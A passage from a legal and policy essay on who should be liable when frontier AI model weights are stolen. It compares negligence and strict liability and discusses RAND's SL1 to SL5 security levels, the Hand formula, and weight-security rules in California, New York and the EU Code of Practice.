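A theft could cause more damage than the developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The table uses his figures for cost and risk. The last two columns show the cost of each regime plus the developer's expected payout, which is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the $5 billion it could lose.

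| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Developer's total under strict liability | Developer's total under negligence, if a court requires the advanced regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
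| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is cheapest for the developer. Moving to the advanced regime would cost another $40 million and reduce expected harm to the public by $1 billion, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million. Under negligence, the developer can avoid all liability by taking reasonable care, so the advanced regime is cheapest.

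Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer an incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but by his own figures the incentive is too weak. If a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, but it could instead spend $10 million on the basic regime and accept an expected loss of $50 million. Negligence therefore reduces, but does not solve, the problem of harm that a company can't afford to pay for, which is one reason Ramakrishnan also wants regulation.

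### The case for strict liability

Before either RAND's final report or "Situational Awareness" appeared, biosecurity researchers Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had proposed a stricter rule in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They wanted frontier developers to be liable for catastrophes that follow when their weights spread, whether the company published the weights, leaked them by accident or lost them to an insider or outside attacker. The developer would be liable no matter who finally caused the damage. This rule removes the apparent inconsistency between theft and open release by making developers liable for both.

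The proposal applies only above a threshold of deaths or economic damage that lawmakers would set. It resembles the American rules for nuclear power plants, and lawmakers could likewise cap the liability. Developers would have to buy insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for dangerous models and nothing extra for models with no feasible path to catastrophe, so developers would have a reason to pay for thorough outside evaluations that could lower their premiums.

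Insurance would address the problem of companies that cannot pay, but Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that insurers usually cap coverage and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure. The proposal also limits liability to foreseeable catastrophes and calls for evidence that the risk was known. This would revive arguments about foreseeability and some of the incentive not to investigate.

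Weil argues for strict liability partly because he sees a weakness in negligence. Courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the defendant should have taken, and sometimes no precaution would have worked. Weil is concerned with models that behave in ways nobody can predict or prevent, but the same reasoning applies to theft by the most capable states, which perhaps no private company can keep out.

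Ramakrishnan has several objections to strict liability besides insolvency. His main one is that developers would bear all the costs of their models' misuse but receive only part of the benefits, so they would withhold useful abilities from the public. This is persuasive for publicly released models, where the same ability may help a security engineer and a criminal. It is weaker for theft, because a developer could reduce its risk by improving security instead of restricting what customers can do. Strict liability would still make owning a dangerous model more expensive, which Weil might consider an advantage.

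Existing doctrine is also an obstacle to strict liability. Under the latest Restatement, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects more and more developers to build models with dangerous capabilities. Strict liability also might not protect everyone a thief could hurt. The dissenting judge in the Florida anthrax case wanted to apply it instead of negligence, but he would have limited the laboratory's duty to people it should have recognised as likely to be injured by contact with the material, which in his view excluded the general public.

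Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence fails when no precaution would work. A court can find that an activity was too dangerous to carry on at all. He quotes a judge in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the street. The judge said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. By the same reasoning, a developer unable to protect an extremely dangerous model might be negligent for creating or keeping it. But courts sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, because they doubt their own competence or prefer to leave these decisions to other branches of government. A family would have a much easier case if it could identify an ordinary precaution that the developer had neglected.

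## How much security the law could require

A plaintiff trying to show that a developer neglected a precaution needs some account of what a careful developer would have done, and so does a legislature that wants to require precautions. Both are likely to start from the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level should stop the attackers in the operational class of the same number and includes the measures of the levels below it.

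### RAND's security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs | Strong |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, well-guarded encryption keys, outside security reviews | Strong |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security | Some dispute over details |
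| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | Deep disagreement |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Deep disagreement |

SL3 matters most in the example of the employee who copies the weights. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it considered them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a developer could follow ordinary best practice and still be unprepared for a dishonest employee. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions may need more than one person's approval.

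Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer that gave hundreds of employees access could call one of the latter as a witness. It would have more trouble explaining why those employees could copy the weights, because RAND recommended restricted software that lets people work with a model without copying them.

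RAND expected to correct its benchmarks over time. It accepted that a company might reach the same goal in a different way, so a missing measure does not prove carelessness. A company could also have many measures in place, including excellent network security, and still be careless if it forgot a second copy of the weights on a weaker system. But RAND thought the benchmarks could show whether a company "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a security level, and an expert witness could use them for that purpose.

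A court would still have to decide which security level a particular model needs, because RAND did not. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights likewise describes what protection against a given attacker probably requires and leaves companies to decide what deserves protecting.

### Where developers stand

Developers do not generally publish their own RAND security levels. In her talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart informally estimated that, as of May that year, most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some remained much lower. Thiergart knows the field well, but she also advocates for stronger security, as co-lead of a cross-industry task force that wants American companies to be able to adopt SL5 within three years.

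Her estimate is now more than a year old, and a better one would be hard to produce. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed basic questions for future work: what each level concretely requires, when it applies and how a company can verify that it has reached that level.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation organisation METR found that every developer it studied had promised in its safety policy to secure the weights of models with more concerning capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3, requires access controls, continuous monitoring and audits, among other measures. Anthropic says one aim of the standard is to protect weights from theft.

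Developers' security promises weaken the claim that they will do nothing without a law. The promises also help plaintiffs, because a company that breaks its own security policy will struggle to argue that the policy was too strict.

### Why competition discourages security

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner wrote that each company's need for speed conflicts with the country's need for security. He called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. He argued that the country should prefer secure research at 90% speed to full-speed research that China can immediately steal. He also thought that improving security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden government crackdown later.

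Competition alone does not explain weak security. Aschenbrenner himself points out that quantitative trading firms compete fiercely, yet keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. A leak would wipe out the firm's profits, so the firm has a strong reason to prevent one. An AI company also loses something valuable when a thief takes its weights, but it does not bear most of the harm if the thief then uses them to attack a hospital. The case for a legal duty is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders.

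A developer could not escape liability just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court held the owners liable, writing that an industry may lag "in the adoption of new and available devices". By the same reasoning, a court could find that the whole AI industry should have reached SL3 sooner.

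### Precautions that no company can take alone

Hand's reasoning depends on the devices being available, so it is harder to apply to SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. Companies still needed specialised hardware that would let them serve customers while keeping the weights isolated.

Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion. He wanted data centres, including those that serve customers, cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in secure rooms like those used for classified material, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the defences. Only a government can vet staff so intensively or threaten them with prison for leaking secrets, and he believed private companies lacked the necessary expertise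 in state attacks. *AI Security Priorities* also concludes that no single company can handle threats from states. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both that paper and RAND's 2024 report, so its support is not fully independent.

Even if a court excuses a firm for lacking SL5, the firm can still be negligent in how it prepares for attacks by states. It could ask for government help, keep fewer copies of the weights, or delay a model until it can protect it. Ramakrishnan's point that some activities may be too dangerous to carry on at all would support a delay, though courts would hesitate to order one.

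RAND warned that some of the higher-level measures might take years, and advised companies that need to raise their security by several levels quickly to start the slow work early. A developer that ignored this advice could not fairly use the resulting lack of time as an excuse.

A developer with poor security might still have a defence if a leading state stole its weights. It could argue that the state would have defeated SL3 too, so the missing precautions made no difference. RAND's experts disagreed too widely to settle whether SL3 would have stopped the theft. At one extreme was the view that SL3 could stop every attacker, and at the other that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

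### Weighing the cost of security against the harm

Hand also wrote the best-known test for how much care is reasonable. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm the accident would cause. In its modern form, the Hand formula requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

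The table applies the formula to two successive security upgrades. All the figures are invented.

| Upgrade | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm prevented if the disaster costs $10 billion | Expected harm prevented if it costs $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $150 million | $75 billion |
| Second | $5 billion | Falls from 0.5% to 0.3% | $20 million | $10 billion |

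If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the developer owes the first upgrade but not the second. The first cuts the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $150 million, three times its cost. The second costs $5 billion and prevents only $20 million of expected harm. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the developer owes both, because the second upgrade becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds $2.5 trillion.

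Whether the law could require expensive security therefore depends on an estimate of harm that neither RAND nor Aschenbrenner provides. RAND's scores for individual attack methods cannot be used to estimate the probability either. A court could require the first upgrade without precise figures for harm or probability, because that upgrade pays for itself if the harm exceeds about $3.3 billion.

Slower research is also a cost. Suppose the first upgrade delays work worth $1 billion a year to the company, another invented figure. The upgrade then no longer passes the test for a $10 billion disaster. But if the company loses that money because customers move to a rival, the rival gains much of it. A judge concerned with the cost to society should therefore count less than the full $1 billion. A statute that binds every developer would reduce the loss of customers to rivals, at least among the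 companies it covers.

A legislature could also count harms that a court would probably leave out, such as the loss of America's lead in AI. If lawmakers find Aschenbrenner's worst scenarios credible, those scenarios therefore support legislation more strongly than they support a negligence claim.

### What lawmakers have required

California, New York and the European Union have addressed the security of model weights. Some of their measures require companies to secure the weights, while others mainly require them to disclose their security plans and follow them.

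| Measure | What it asks of developers | Who enforces it | Does the text name either work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Reasonable security suited to the model's risks | State attorney general | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework that covers weight security, and follow it | State attorney general | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State attorney general | No |
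| EU AI Act (2024) | Adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced models | European Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Choose a security goal and meet it, if the company signs | European Commission, when it assesses signatories | Yes, RAND's report |

SB 1047 came closest to the duty that proponents want. It would have required developers to put protections against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, in place before training any model that cost more than $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener's original bill of February 2024 already mentioned the theft of weights, so neither RAND's final report nor "Situational Awareness" could have inspired that provision, though RAND's interim report was already public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a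 false sense of security.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Large frontier developers must now explain in a framework how they secure unreleased weights, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply even if its framework commits it to very little. New York's legislature first passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

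Congress has seen proposals of both kinds. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators outlined a plan to make frontier developers meet cybersecurity standards to prevent models from leaking. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal products liability claim for harm from AI systems. Like existing products liability law, it would be poorly suited to cases involving stolen weights. Neither of the 2025 bills mentions RAND's report or Aschenbrenner's essays. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress also directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys.

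The clearest link between RAND's work and the law is in Europe. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting proposed that signatories meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and work towards higher levels. One of those experts, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 tort article with van der Merwe.

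METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for an imaginary developer, showed how a company might apply that draft. The developer would reach SL3 before building a model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons capable of mass casualties, and SL4 or higher before building one that could automate much of AI research. METR noted that nobody had yet developed the measures for SL4 and above, so a company that adopted this text might have to stop work at that point.

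The final Code dropped the requirement to meet SL3. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, each signatory instead names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which leaves the minimum close to SL3 in practice. Signatories must also describe how their security compares with relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

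Many of the Code's measures also appear in RAND's benchmarks. Signatories keep a register of every copy of the weights, check the backgrounds of people who might gain access, and limit how many people can bypass the restricted software. Some measures come from RAND's higher levels, such as confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. A company may substitute its own measures if they achieve the same objectives. The Code exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, so companies don't have to protect a model that would give a thief nothing new.

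The duty in the AI Act is mandatory, even for companies that choose not to sign the Code of Practice. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that could shape expectations worldwide. An American plaintiff could cite the chapter as evidence of what reasonable care requires, especially against a company that had signed it, though the court would not have to follow it.

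### Objections to a mandate

Critics worry that detailed rules will make companies work on the wrong things. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that parts of the draft were inflexible, went beyond the AI Act and would use up limited resources for little clear benefit. RAND had already warned that an overly prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular needs, and *AI Security Priorities* cautions against rigid checklists that become obsolete as threats change. The final Code answers much of this objection by letting companies substitute other measures, but this also makes it harder for a regulator to prove a violation.

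A rule can also cover too many companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the AI Act's threshold, which is based on the computing power used to train a model, might soon cover hundreds of models. They also urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Without enough skilled staff, an agency would largely have to trust what a company says about its own security.

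Some of the people recommending stricter standards would profit from them. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that Lahav co-founded and part-owns Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies. Independent reviewers checked the agenda with this conflict in mind. A legislature should want evidence from people with no financial stake in stricter standards, although the conflict does not make the agenda's recommendations wrong.

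The most serious objection concerns staff. Thiergart supports SL5 but thinks ordinary government methods would not work in the AI industry, because companies rely heavily on engineers who are not American citizens, security clearances take too long, and strict limits on sharing information would slow research too much. She suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards would help pay for security that benefits the public, but a company could decline them and leave its weights poorly protected.
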